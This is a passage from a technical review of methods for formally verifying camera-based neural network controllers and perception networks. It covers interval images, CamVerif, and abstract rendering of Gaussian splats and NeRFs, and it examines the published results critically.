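An interval image is a set of pixel ranges, so a neural network verifier can take it as input. The 2024 method uses alpha-beta-CROWN, a descendant of the CROWN algorithm. For each of the three directions, the verifier checks whether any image within the ranges could make the network choose that direction. The method moves the box in every direction the verifier can't rule out and repeats the process from each new box, building a tree of boxes from the start to the target.

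If a branch of the tree hits a triangle, the method traces only the colliding part of the box back to the last box where the tree split. If the tree never split, every drone in the starting box takes this path and the collision is real. Otherwise, the method computes an interval image for that smaller part. If the verifier allows only the direction that leads to the collision, the method traces the part back to the previous split. If the verifier excludes that direction, the collision is spurious.

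When several directions remain possible, the method cuts the part into small cubes and tests each one. It keeps the cubes that must go towards the collision, discards those that can't, and cuts up the rest again. After a set number of rounds, it uses exact invariant regions for any cubes that remain. This process, called abstraction refinement, does detailed work only where a possible collision requires it. In the three-pixel example, cutting the box $-1<x\le1$ at $x=0$ leaves two boxes with one exact image each.

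### What interval images made possible

Habeeb and colleagues compared their new tool, CamVerif, with AirVerif on the old scenes and on much larger ones. The table shows some of the drone results, with the 2023 times for CheckSafety added.

| Scene | Edges | Verdict | CheckSafety | AirVerif with grouping | CamVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 36 | Safe | 54 s | 3 min | 3.4 min |
| Road 17 | 171 | Unsafe | 3.2 min | 2.8 min | 1.8 min |
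| Road 6 | 336 | Safe | Over 30 min | 17 min | 12 min |
| Road 7 | 636 | Safe | Over 30 min | 28 min | 4.8 h |
| Buildings | 5,187 | Safe | Not reported | Did not finish | 48 min |
| London 1 | 68,400 | Safe | Not reported | Did not finish | 82 h |

CamVerif settled 28 of 33 runs, and AirVerif settled 15. In the Buildings scene, AirVerif had found only 22 regions of the starting cube after more than nine hours, while CamVerif computed the cube's interval image in three minutes.

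AirVerif, the older tool, was still faster on several small scenes. For one with 39 edges, it needed two minutes, while CamVerif needed more than three hours because it had to split the box into 240 pieces to rule out three spurious collisions. The experiments also included a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. CamVerif proved the robot safe in five warehouse models with up to 50,376 edges. The proofs took from 71 minutes to 36 hours.

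In the remaining five runs, where the target was 25.5 m away instead of 6.5 or 10.5 m, CamVerif found neither a proof of safety nor a real collision in 20 hours. The paper says CamVerif would prove all the scenes safe given enough time, but the experiments don't show this.

The London result is weaker than it looks because the proof doesn't depend on the controller. CamVerif's tree had 403 boxes, and the verifier didn't exclude any direction at any box. The proof therefore covers every possible sequence of left, right and straight, so a drone that picked its directions at random would also have been safe. In a second London scene with 95,850 edges, the verifier excluded 5 of 1,191 directions. In Road 1, it excluded two of the three directions at every box, so that proof does depend on the controller. Geng and colleagues similarly judge that geometry-based bounds work well in structured settings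 such as lane keeping but struggle in unstructured ones.

The flights also involve few decisions. The tree for Road 1 has only 12 boxes for a 10.5 m flight, so each step must average at least 0.87 m. The real drone takes an image about every 33 milliseconds, and it would have to fly at more than 26 m/s to cover that distance between images. If the modeled drone flies at 1 m/s, as the printed command matrix suggests, it gets a new image only about once a second, and the same flight would take more than 300 steps at the real drone's image rate.

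### What the scene model assumes

Both papers assume the scene is synthetic and fully known. Each surface has a fixed colour, nothing moves, and there is no weather or image noise. The drone is a single point, though Habeeb and colleagues say the method extends easily to a vehicle with a polyhedral shape. They suggest building triangle models of real test tracks with existing reconstruction methods.

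The renderer's simplified depth calculation can also put the wrong object in front. The 2024 formulas interpolate depth linearly across the image, which isn't correct in perspective. For example, if a wall runs from 10 m to 110 m away, the point halfway across its image is about 18 m away, but the formulas give 60 m. A tree 30 m away should be hidden behind the wall at that point, but the renderer would draw it in front. Interpolating the reciprocal of depth would fix this.

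The restriction on turning matters most for the drone. In the model, the drone slides sideways while its camera keeps looking straight ahead. If the camera turned 30 degrees with the drone, whatever was at the centre of the image would shift by about 39 pixels, in an image 49 pixels wide. A proof based on this model therefore gives little assurance about a drone that turns.

The 2023 paper proposes a partial remedy in which every command turns the camera by a fixed angle. All the drones in a region then still share one orientation, and the corner conditions remain linear in position. This wouldn't cover a range of starting orientations, because the conditions would then multiply positions by sines and cosines of an unknown angle. The 2024 paper leaves turning cameras and moving scenes to future work. *Abstract Rendering* (2025), which uses a different scene representation, handles small rotations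 and ran about 14 times faster than interval images in most of its London tests.

The doctoral thesis by Habeeb (2024) includes both methods and also studies controllers that change after the proof. Retraining a network normally invalidates any proof about it. The thesis aims to transfer a safety proof from the old network to the new one by bounding how far their outputs can differ on the same inputs, and how far the vehicles they control can then drift apart. It tests this on a rocket landing system. *Abstractions for Scalable Verification of AI-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Prabhakar, 2026), a talk by a co-author of both papers, again covers perception systems that include a camera model.

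## Bounding every image of a reconstructed scene

All the triangle scenes were synthetic. To prove something about a controller at a real airport, a verifier needs a model of that airport, and there are two common ways to build one from photographs. A Gaussian splat scene stores the place as thousands of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores it as neural networks that give the colour and opacity at any point in space. Both can look much more like a photograph than flat-coloured triangles, but their renderers are more complicated.

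Li, Ji, Zhong, Zhang and Mitra developed a way to run these renderers on a whole range of camera poses at once. As with interval images, the result is a colour range for each pixel. The camera can turn as well as move, and the scene can vary. They describe the method in two 2025 papers that share the main title *Abstract Rendering*. The first, from March, covers splat scenes with a tool called AbstractSplat. The second, from the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December, adds NeRFs and calls the tool AbstractRender.

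### How blobs become a pixel

Each Gaussian in a splat scene has a centre $\mu$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, an opacity $o$ between 0 and 1, and a colour $c$. The covariance matrix describes the blob's size, shape and direction. For a round blob with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, it has $\sigma^2$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The renderer finds the colour of a pixel at position $u$ as follows:

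1. Express each Gaussian in camera coordinates. With the camera at position $T$, the centre becomes $R(\mu-T)$ and the covariance $R\Sigma R^\top$. (The NeurIPS listing leaves out the $R^\top$.)
2. Project the centre to an image position $m$ with the pinhole equations. Project the shape with $\Sigma_p=J\,R\Sigma R^\top J^\top$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the pinhole projection at the blob's centre.
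3. Compute how opaque the Gaussian is at this pixel:

$$a=o\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(u-m)^\top\,\Sigma_p^{-1}\,(u-m)\Big)$$

4. Sort the Gaussians by depth, nearest first.
5. Blend their colours. Each Gaussian contributes its own colour, dimmed by everything in front of it:

$$\text{colour}=\sum_i a_i c_i\prod_{j<i}(1-a_j)$$

Suppose a round blob with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and an opacity of 0.8 is 10 m straight ahead of a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels. Its standard deviation in the image is $250\times0.2/10=5$ pixels. The blob's opacity is 0.8 at its centre, 0.49 at a pixel 5 pixels away, and 0.11 at 10 pixels.

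Step 2 is an approximation, because a perspective view of a Gaussian blob isn't exactly Gaussian. This doesn't affect the proof, which is about the images this renderer produces.

### How a neural radiance field becomes a pixel

For each pixel, a NeRF renderer computes the direction of the ray through that pixel and places $N$ evenly spaced sample points along it, up to a maximum distance $L$. With $L=10$ m and $N=5$, the points are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 m from the camera.

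At each point, one network gives an opacity value $o$ and another gives a colour, which may depend on the direction of view. The value $o$ works like a density, so the renderer converts it into the fraction of light that one stretch of the ray blocks:

$$a=1-\exp(-oL/N)$$

With $o=0.35$ and stretches of 2 m, a point blocks about half the light. The renderer then blends the points with the same sum as for splats. It doesn't need to sort them because they already lie in order along the ray.

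### Putting a range of poses through the renderer

If the camera in the splat example can move up to 10 cm to either side, the blob's centre can move up to 2.5 pixels either way. The pixel that was 5 pixels from the centre is then between 2.5 and 7.5 pixels away, and the blob's opacity there is between 0.26 and 0.71. For a white blob on a black background, the pixel's brightness has the same bounds.

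Abstract rendering uses CROWN to compute bounds for every Gaussian and every pixel. Most of the renderer consists of additions, multiplications and exponentials, which CROWN already handles.

Division by depth needs more care. The March paper avoids it by multiplying the projected position by the depth and $J$ by the square of the depth. The extra factors cancel when the renderer computes the opacity, so the result is the same. The only division left is in the matrix inverse. A similar step made the corner conditions for triangles linear. The NeurIPS version goes back to dividing by depth.

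The matrix inverse, the sort and the blending sum are still a problem. CROWN either can't handle them or bounds them loosely because the same uncertain number appears in several places.

### Inverting an uncertain matrix

The usual formula for the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ gives $d/(ad-bc)$ as the top left entry. Let $a$ lie between 0.6 and 0.9, $d$ between 0.9 and 1.3, and $b$ and $c$ between −0.02 and 0.02. If we bound the numerator and denominator separately, the result lies between 0.77 and 2.41, but the true range is 1.11 to 1.67. The upper limit of 2.41 uses $d=1.3$ in the numerator and $d=0.9$ in the denominator, although $d$ has the same value in both places.

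Li, Ji and colleagues replace the division with a Taylor series. They choose a reference matrix $X_0$ near the middle of the range and invert it once. For any other matrix $X$ in the range, let $\Delta=-(X-X_0)X_0^{-1}$. Then

$$X^{-1}=X_0^{-1}\,(I+\Delta+\Delta^2+\Delta^3+\cdots),$$

which needs only additions and multiplications. The method stops after the term $\Delta^k$ and widens the bounds to cover the terms it left out. Their total size is at most

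$$\|X_0^{-1}\|\;\frac{\|\Delta\|^{k+1}}{1-\|\Delta\|}.$$

The same idea works for ordinary numbers. To bound $1/x$ for $x$ between 0.6 and 0.9, take 0.75 as the reference, so that $\Delta$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. At $x=0.6$, stopping at $k=2$ gives 1.653, while the true value is 1.667. The formula's error bound is 0.013. With AbstractSplat's default of $k=8$, the bound is less than a millionth.

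The series converges only if $\|\Delta\|$ is below 1. If the range of matrices is too wide for that, AbstractSplat splits it.

Both papers test this on the matrix above and measure the width of the bounds over all four entries together. The determinant formula gives a width of 1.22 and the Taylor series 0.70, while random sampling gives 0.66. (Both papers print −0.2 as the lower limit for $b$, but the reported widths only fit −0.02. With −0.2, the true width would be 0.79, which is more than the bound that is supposed to contain it.)

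Long, thin Gaussians still cause trouble. In one example from the March paper, the Gaussian is about seven times as long as it is wide in the image. Its covariance entries vary by about 1% or less, but the top left entry of the inverse ranges from 37.9 to 51.9. Computing the inverse involves dividing by the determinant, which is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, roughly 0.111 and 0.103, so a small change in either number changes the inverse a lot.

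Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians, which made the bounds visibly tighter. The proof applies to the retrained scene, which may match the photographs slightly less well.

### Replacing the sort

When the camera pose varies, so does each Gaussian's depth, and a verifier that bounds the depths separately may not know which Gaussian is in front. An appendix to the NeurIPS paper has a small example. Two white Gaussians have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 at some pixel. Their depths are $x$ and $x+1$, where $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The first is always one unit nearer, so the pixel's brightness is always

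$$0.8+(1-0.8)\times0.5=0.9.$$

The separate depth ranges are −1 to 1 and 0 to 2. They overlap, so the verifier concludes that either Gaussian could come first. After sorting, the front opacity could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and so could the back one. The fraction of light that passes the front Gaussian lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The limits on brightness are then

$$0.5+0.2\times0.5=0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8+0.5\times0.8=1.2.$$

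The upper limit is brighter than white because it counts the 0.8 Gaussian twice, once in front and once behind, and lets through as much light as if the 0.5 Gaussian were in front. Not knowing the order isn't the real problem, since swapping the Gaussians gives a brightness of $0.5+0.5\times0.8$, which is also 0.9.

The repair leaves the Gaussians unsorted and compares them in pairs. Let $\mathrm{Ind}(z)$ be 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Gaussian $j$ dims Gaussian $i$ only if it is nearer, so

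$$\text{colour}=\sum_i a_i c_i\prod_j\big(1-a_j\,\mathrm{Ind}(d_i-d_j)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the depth of Gaussian $i$. In the example, $d_2-d_1=(x+1)-x=1$. The $x$ cancels, as it did in the throttle example at the start, so the verifier knows that the first Gaussian dims the second and that the second doesn't dim the first. The formula gives exactly 0.9.

Li and colleagues also tried a scene with a red, a green and a blue Gaussian, moving the camera by up to 0.3 in each coordinate. At one pixel, the upper limit on red was 0.6526 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison. The highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

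The cancellation works for any camera that moves without turning, because every depth then changes by the same amount. When the camera turns, the depth order of some pairs can change. If two Gaussians are 5 m apart sideways, a turn of 0.01 radians changes the difference between their depths by about 5 cm. They keep their order if their depths differ by more than that, but may swap if they are closer.

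When two Gaussians may swap order, pairwise comparison can give looser bounds than sorting. Suppose the order of the two white Gaussians is unknown and the verifier treats each indicator separately as a number from 0 to 1. The lower limit is then computed as if each Gaussian dims the other, and the upper limit as if neither does. This gives a range of 0.5 to 1.3, while sorting gives 0.6 to 1.2. The method therefore depends on most pairs having a clear order, which is more likely when the range of angles is small.

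The two formulas also disagree when two depths are equal. Sorting puts one of the white Gaussians first and gives 0.9, while the indicators are both 0 and give 1.3. The papers claim that the formulas match for every input, but the proof assumes that no two depths are equal. A rule for breaking ties, such as always treating the lower-numbered Gaussian as nearer, would fix this.

### Blending from back to front

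Even when the order is known, bounding the blending sum term by term similarly gives too wide a range, because the opacity of the nearest point appears in its own term and in the term of every point behind it. If a white point with opacity $a_1$ between 0.7 and 0.9 lies in front of a white point with opacity 0.5, the brightness is $a_1+(1-a_1)\times0.5$, which lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0.75 to 1.05.

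The NeurIPS paper rearranges the sum so that each opacity enters at only one step. Starting with black behind the farthest point, the renderer works towards the camera and updates the colour $p$ at each point:

$$p\;\leftarrow\;a_ic_i+(1-a_i)\,p$$

In the paper's example, five points have known brightness, and each point's opacity may vary by 0.1 either way. The new $p$ increases with the old one and is linear in $a_i$, so its extremes occur at the ends of the opacity ranges and we can work them out by hand.

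| Point | Brightness | Opacity | Blended brightness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (farthest) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.73 to 0.849 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.838 to 0.940 |
| 1 (nearest) | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.827 to 0.926 |

The last row gives the exact range. AbstractRender's bounds, 0.826 to 0.926, are nearly exact, while the original form of the sum gives wider bounds of 0.780 to 1.029. Sampling 10,000 random combinations gave 0.831 to 0.922, slightly short of the exact range at both ends.

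The rearranged sum takes longer to compute because the verifier has to go through the points one at a time. It also requires the points to stay in a fixed order, which is always the case in a NeRF but only holds in a splat scene while the camera doesn't turn.

### What the soundness theorem covers

The March paper proves that AbstractSplat is sound, meaning that for every camera and scene in the given sets, the colour the splat renderer computes lies within AbstractSplat's bounds. The proof goes through the renderer line by line. If the true inputs to an operation lie within their bounds, its output also lies within its bounds, because the linear functions enclose the operation over the whole range.

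One step in the proof needs a small correction. It places the matrix inverse in the union of the set of possible lower bounds and the set of possible upper bounds, but the inverse lies between those bounds and may belong to neither set. The worked example correctly uses the whole range from the lowest to the highest value.

The main theorem of the NeurIPS paper is that both renderers can be built entirely from operations that piecewise linear functions can enclose as tightly as we like, provided we cut the input range into small enough pieces. The theorem concerns how tight the bounds can become rather than whether they are sound, but the line-by-line argument for soundness also works for the NeRF renderer.

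The tightness claim doesn't hold at the indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1, so the paper cuts the range where two depths are equal. If a white Gaussian with an opacity of 0.8 swaps places with a black one with an opacity of 0.5, the pixel itself jumps between 0.8 and 0.4, and, as with pixel rounding, smaller ranges don't remove the jump. Cutting at every possible swap would also be impractical with thousands of Gaussians.

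The theorem applies to the renderer as the paper defines it, which is simpler than the standard one in several ways. Each Gaussian has a single RGB colour. In the standard renderer, as described in *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Gaussian's colour varies with viewing direction, and a background colour shows through wherever the Gaussians don't block all the light. Fixed colours can't reproduce a reflection on a wet runway that moves as the aircraft descends. The NeRF version allows colour to depend on direction.

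The renderer as printed also includes every Gaussian in the scene, even those behind the camera. The runway network had the same problem with points behind the camera. A practical renderer discards these Gaussians, so a sound tool must account for any that are in front of the camera from some poses and behind it from others. The bounds on division also fail for Gaussians with depth close to zero, so the theorem can't hold for every set of cameras, although it is stated for "any" set.

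As Xu and colleagues note, abstract rendering certifies how an image varies and doesn't measure its error against observed colours.

### How tight the bounds are

The papers measure tightness by the gap at each pixel, which is the distance between its upper and lower colour bounds, treating red, green and blue as coordinates from 0 to 1. The largest possible gap is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2}=\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Bounds that far apart give no information, because they allow the pixel to be any colour.

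For comparison, Ji and colleagues cut each range of poses into hundreds or thousands of parts and rendered 50 images from each. The true gap between the brightest and darkest values is at least as large as the gap in these samples and at most as large as the computed gap. The table shows most of the NeurIPS results.

| Scene | Gaussians | Camera motion | Image size | Time for splats | Mean gap, splats | Mean gap, NeRF | Mean gap, sampling |
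|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 43,543 | 0.1 rad turn | 80 × 80 | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Chair | 46,108 | 0.1 rad turn | 50 × 50 | 17 min | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drums | 50,877 | 0.1 m | 50 × 50 | 5 min | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Road with trees | 113,368 | 2 m | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Road with trees | 113,368 | 10 m | 72 × 72 | 24 min | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
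| Garden | 524,407 | 0.5 m | 100 × 100 | 20 min | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Airport | 617,371 | 0.03 rad roll | 160 × 160 | 30 min | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The bounds are close to the samples for the chair and the drums. For the road with trees, the mean gap for splats is more than four times the sampled gap at 2 m. The first three scenes show a single object on an empty background, where many pixels never change. These pixels lower the mean gap, so the gaps on the object itself must be larger.

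The maximum gap is 1.73 in four of the nine tests, for both splats and NeRFs, so at least one pixel in each of those abstract images could be any colour. In the other five tests it is between 1.53 and 1.70. Some of this gap reflects real variation in colour, since the sampled images of the chair contain a pixel with a gap of 1.72, where an edge between light and dark passes over it.

The abstract of the NeurIPS paper and the *Abstract Rendering* project page both give an over-approximation error of up to 3%. Neither explains the figure, and it doesn't follow from these results. If we divide the difference between the computed and sampled mean gaps by 1.73, the result ranges from 0% for the chair's NeRF to 21% for the airport's splats.

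Ji and colleagues attribute the tighter NeRF bounds to the rearranged blending sum. That is probably part of the reason, but the test doesn't isolate its effect. The two kinds of scene come from separate reconstructions, and by the paper's quality measures, most of the NeRFs match their source images less closely. A blurrier scene changes less when the camera moves. The results table also has only one set of sampled gaps, and its values for the bulldozer and the trees match those in the March paper, which rendered only splats.

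The splat results for the road with trees are also the same as in March, before the NeurIPS paper introduced the rearranged sum. The camera doesn't turn in those tests, so the depth order is fixed and the sum would be valid. Li and colleagues attribute most of the looseness in their March results to the repeated multiplications in the pairwise formula, so using the sum might tighten the splat bounds, with time as the only drawback.

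### Splitting the range and the cost in time

The tools usually split the range of poses into parts and combine the results. In the March tests, using 200 parts instead of 100 for the 10 m movement along the road reduced the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41 but increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

Without splitting, the bounds can be very loose even for small movements. In the March test on the garden, a movement of 0.05 m gave a mean gap of 1.10, compared with 0.08 from sampling. At the airport, turning the camera by 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) gave 0.40, compared with 0.02 from sampling. The rendered images hardly change over these ranges, so nearly all of the gap comes from the looseness of the bounds.

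The pairwise formula would also need almost 13 billion comparisons to cover every pair of Gaussians in the road scene. AbstractSplat reduces the computation by dividing the image into square tiles and processing the Gaussians for each tile in batches. Larger tiles and batches are faster but take more memory. For a 48 × 48 image of the road, tiles of 4 × 4 pixels took 283 seconds and 2.2 GB of memory, while tiles of 8 × 8 took 110 seconds and 14.9 GB. With the larger tiles, increasing the batch from 2,000 Gaussians to 30,000 cut the time from 256 to 91 seconds and roughly doubled the memory.

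Camera resolution is a bigger obstacle. Bounding a 96 × 96 image of the road took 256 seconds for a single small range of poses. At the same time per pixel, a 1920 × 1080 image would take 16 hours. The NeurIPS tests ran on an A100, a graphics card built for data centres.

### Letting the scene vary

The same calculation can treat properties of the scene as uncertain, which the interval image method for triangles doesn't do. Li and colleagues kept the camera still in front of the road scene and varied two trees. In separate tests, they made the trees redder by up to 0.5, moved them by up to 1 m, and made them nearly transparent, with the exact transparency uncertain. A proof over such a range could cover a tree whose exact position is unknown.

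Changes in colour are the simplest case for splats. With a fixed camera and fixed shapes, the blending weights don't change, so each pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the Gaussians' colours. Linear bounds on that sum are exact. Changes in position or opacity alter the weights and go through the repeated multiplications. When Ji and colleagues varied the opacity of objects in the road scene by 0.2, the mean gap was 0.59, compared with 0.27 from sampling. When they varied positions by 0.2, it was 0.41, compared with 0.25.

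The NeRF experiments varied the hue or saturation of the whole scene. The bounds were slightly looser than the sampled values for the bulldozer (0.17 versus 0.14 for a hue change of 0.15) and much looser for the chair (0.65 versus 0.37 for a hue change of 0.2).

### Compared with interval images

The March paper compares AbstractSplat with the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues on two of their scenes, the road with trees and the streets of London. Li and colleagues converted the scenes' triangles to splats by training the splats on rendered images of the triangles. The test images are all 49 × 49 pixels, and the camera can move by the stated distance in every direction.

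| Scene and movement | Time, splats | Time, interval images | Mean gap, splats | Mean gap, interval images | Max gap, splats | Max gap, interval images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, view A, 0.01 m | 125 s | 222 s | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| Trees, view A, 0.02 m | 124 s | 251 s | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Trees, view B, 0.01 m | 84 s | 110 s | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Trees, view B, 0.02 m | 88 s | 120 s | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
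| London, view A, 0.01 m | 105 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| London, view A, 0.03 m | 111 s | 29 min | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| London, view B, 0.01 m | 108 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.60 |
| London, view B, 0.03 m | 104 s | 29 min | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.63 | 1.65 |

The paper describes AbstractSplat as 2 to 14 times faster while preserving precision, but the listed times give a range from 1.3 to about 17. AbstractSplat's mean gap is at least as large as that of the interval images in every test, and it grows quickly with the size of the movement. Its maximum gap is smaller in seven of the eight tests. Triangles have hard edges, so a pixel near an edge may change colour completely, while blobs fade gradually. This probably explains the difference in maximum gaps, and it also means the two methods bound somewhat different images.

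Li and colleagues suggest using the time saved to split the range and tighten the bounds. In three dimensions, splitting quickly uses up that time. Covering the 0.03 m range in London takes 27 ranges of 0.01 m, because each side of the cube needs three. At 105 seconds each, they would take 47 minutes, which is longer than the single interval image takes. The mean gap might then be about as small as the interval image's, but the paper doesn't test this.

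The clearest advantage over interval images is that the camera can turn. In the London scene, a turn of up to 0.001 radians took about a minute to process and gave a mean gap of 0.51. If the camera has the same 68-pixel focal length as in the earlier drone tests, that turn shifts the image by less than a tenth of a pixel, so the bounds are very loose for such a small change. The drone in those tests changed direction by 30 degrees at a time, and covering one such turn would take about 260 ranges this small, or nearly four hours of computation for a single camera position.

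## Passing sets of images through the network and round the loop

A network verifier such as CROWN can take the pixel ranges from abstract rendering as input, just as it can take interval images. For a classifier, if the resulting lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bounds on all the other scores, this proves that the network classifies every image within those ranges correctly.

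### Images no camera could take

Like interval images, these ranges don't record which pixel values occur together. Suppose a bright marker one pixel wide exactly covers the left of two neighbouring pixels on a dark background. If the camera's movement shifts the marker right by a fraction $x$ of a pixel in the image, the left pixel has brightness $1-x$ and the right one has brightness $x$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, each pixel takes every value from 0 to 1, but the two always add up to 1. The ranges also allow both pixels to be dark, as if there were no marker, or both to be fully bright, which would require a marker two pixels wide.

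Suppose a simple detector adds the two pixels and subtracts 0.5, and a positive output means it has found the marker. The true output is always 0.5. A verifier that uses only the pixel ranges gets a lower bound of −0.5, so it can't rule out a miss.

The verifier can do better if the renderer also supplies linear bounds on each pixel in terms of the pose. Working backwards from the output $y$, CROWN first reaches a bound in terms of the pixels $p_k$:

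$$y\;\ge\;b+\sum_k c_k\,p_k$$

With plain ranges, it then replaces each pixel with one end of its range. With linear bounds, it replaces each pixel with a line in the pose $s$, using the lower line where $c_k$ is positive and the upper line where it is negative. It adds up all the lines before finding the worst pose, which has to be the same for every pixel. In the example, the sum is $(1-x)+x-0.5=0.5$, which is exact. If the lines leave a margin of 0.05 on either side of each pixel's true value, the bound is still 0.4.

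A line can't closely fit a pixel value that jumps from dark to bright, so this would help less with the hard edges of triangles than with the soft edges of Gaussian blobs.

The other remedy is to split the range of poses. If $x$ varies by only a tenth, plain ranges also give a bound of 0.4. But a real image may have hundreds of pixels along the edges of objects, and the verifier may set them all to their worst values at once, so the range has to be split into much smaller parts.

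The abstract images in *Abstract Rendering* can hold either plain ranges or linear constraints. But Ji and colleagues say one limitation is that they bound each pixel independently and ignore correlations between neighbours, so their certifications probably used plain ranges.

### Certifying a classifier on a full circle of views

Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The camera circles an object at a fixed distance and height, and the method divides the circle into equal partitions. In the table, "correct in samples" is the share of partitions where the classifier passed a test on sampled images, and "certified" is the share with a proof.

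| Object and scene | Distance | Partitions | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 40 m | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Car, splats | 8 m | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Truck, splats | 4 m | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Airplane, NeRF | 40 m | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Car, NeRF | 4 m | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 h |

The share of partitions where the classifier is always right lies between the two percentages, because sampling can miss errors and loose bounds can make a proof fail.

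For the splat scenes, it is probably close to the higher one. Each of the 62,832 partitions covers 0.0001 radians, or about 4 mm of travel at 40 m. Even if the airplane filled an image 80 pixels wide, every part of it would move less than a hundredth of a pixel within a partition. The classifier therefore receives practically the same image throughout, and most of the 21.5-point gap between 96.0% and 74.5% must come from loose bounds. For the truck, the method certified fewer than half of the partitions that passed sampling.

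The low score for the NeRF airplane has a different cause, since the classifier also failed on most of the sampled views. The camera was 36 m above the airplane at a distance of 40 m, so it pointed steeply down, and the training photographs may include few such views.

Each partition of the splat airplane took about a second, so the 19 hours come from the number of partitions. A circle is also a very small set of positions for a vehicle. Cutting a cube with 1 m sides into 4 mm cells gives 15.6 million cells, which would take nearly 200 days at the same speed, even with the camera's orientation fixed.

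The method analysed the full 360° sweep but left at least 23% of it uncertified in every test, although the paper describes its results as tight formal guarantees across the whole sweep. It did best on side views of the airplane and the car, and on the truck seen from the front left. A vehicle passing through an uncertified partition has no guarantee there, however high the overall certified percentage is.

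### Certifying position estimates and detections

The same paper tests two other kinds of network while the camera moves along a straight line. GateNet, which estimates an object's position, was designed to locate gates in drone races, and Ji and colleagues retrained it on the airplane and the truck. A partition counts as certified if GateNet's estimate stays within 20% of the true position. YOLO2 draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. For YOLO2, a partition counts as certified if the score of some box stays above a threshold.

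| Network | Object and scene | Camera range | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateNet | Airplane, splats | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6.0 h |
| GateNet | Truck, splats | 1 m | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5.2 h |
| GateNet | Airplane, NeRF | 20 m | 46.7% | 37.2% | 1.4 h |
| GateNet | Truck, NeRF | 2 m | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 h |
| YOLO2 | Airplane, splats | 6 m | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7.0 h |
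| YOLO2 | Truck, splats | 1 m | 47.2% | 42.4% | 6.1 h |
| YOLO2 | Airplane, NeRF | 3.5 m | 92.2% | 80.4% | 2.0 h |
| YOLO2 | Truck, NeRF | 1.5 m | 100.0% | 71.0% | 1.1 h |

The 20% tolerance is hard to interpret. The splat airplane is 174 m away, so 20% of the distance would be 35 m, but the camera moves over a range of only 6 m. An estimator that ignored the image and always returned the middle of the range would then pass in every partition, yet GateNet passed in only about half of them. Perhaps the tolerance applies to each coordinate separately.

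The detection results are weaker evidence than they may seem. As the paper describes it, the test checks a box's confidence but not its position, so a confident box in the wrong place would pass. The confidence threshold was also only 0.12 in the NeRF scenes, compared with about 0.45 in the splat scenes.

The conference slides for *Abstract Rendering* call all of this an "open loop" pipeline. It takes a pose and outputs a label or an estimate, but the output is not used to move anything. The paper leaves networks that control a vehicle to future work.

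### How errors grow round the loop

To close the loop, a verifier maps a set of states to a set of images, then to a set of commands, and then to a set of next states. Any over-approximation in these sets carries over to the next step.

How fast the set grows depends on whether the verifier records which command goes with which state. The car that steers halfway back to the centre line at each step has the command $-p/2$ at position $p$. If it starts within 1 m of the line, its true next position is $p-p/2=p/2$, which is within 0.5 m. If the verifier records only that $p$ is between −1 and 1 and the command is between −0.5 and 0.5, the next position could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. But the car could reach 1.5 only if it were at $p=1$ and received the command for $p=-1$.

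The table gives the largest distance from the centre line, in metres. In the third column, the verifier keeps the relation between position and command, but its image bounds leave a margin of 0.1 m on the command.

| Steps | True distance | Relation kept, with margin | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
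| 10 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 58 |

The proof fails at the third step if it uses separate ranges, because the edge of the road is at 2.5 m. Using the relation keeps the total margin to at most 0.2 m, because the steering halves the old error before the new one arrives.

The drone proofs with triangle scenes avoided this growth because their controller has three fixed movements, and each one shifts the whole box of positions without stretching it. A controller with a continuous steering angle doesn't have this advantage.

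Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, measured these effects with a trained image generator in place of the camera. They distinguish one-step error, the loss within a single step, from multi-step error, which arises when the verifier rounds the reachable set outwards to whole grid cells before the next step.

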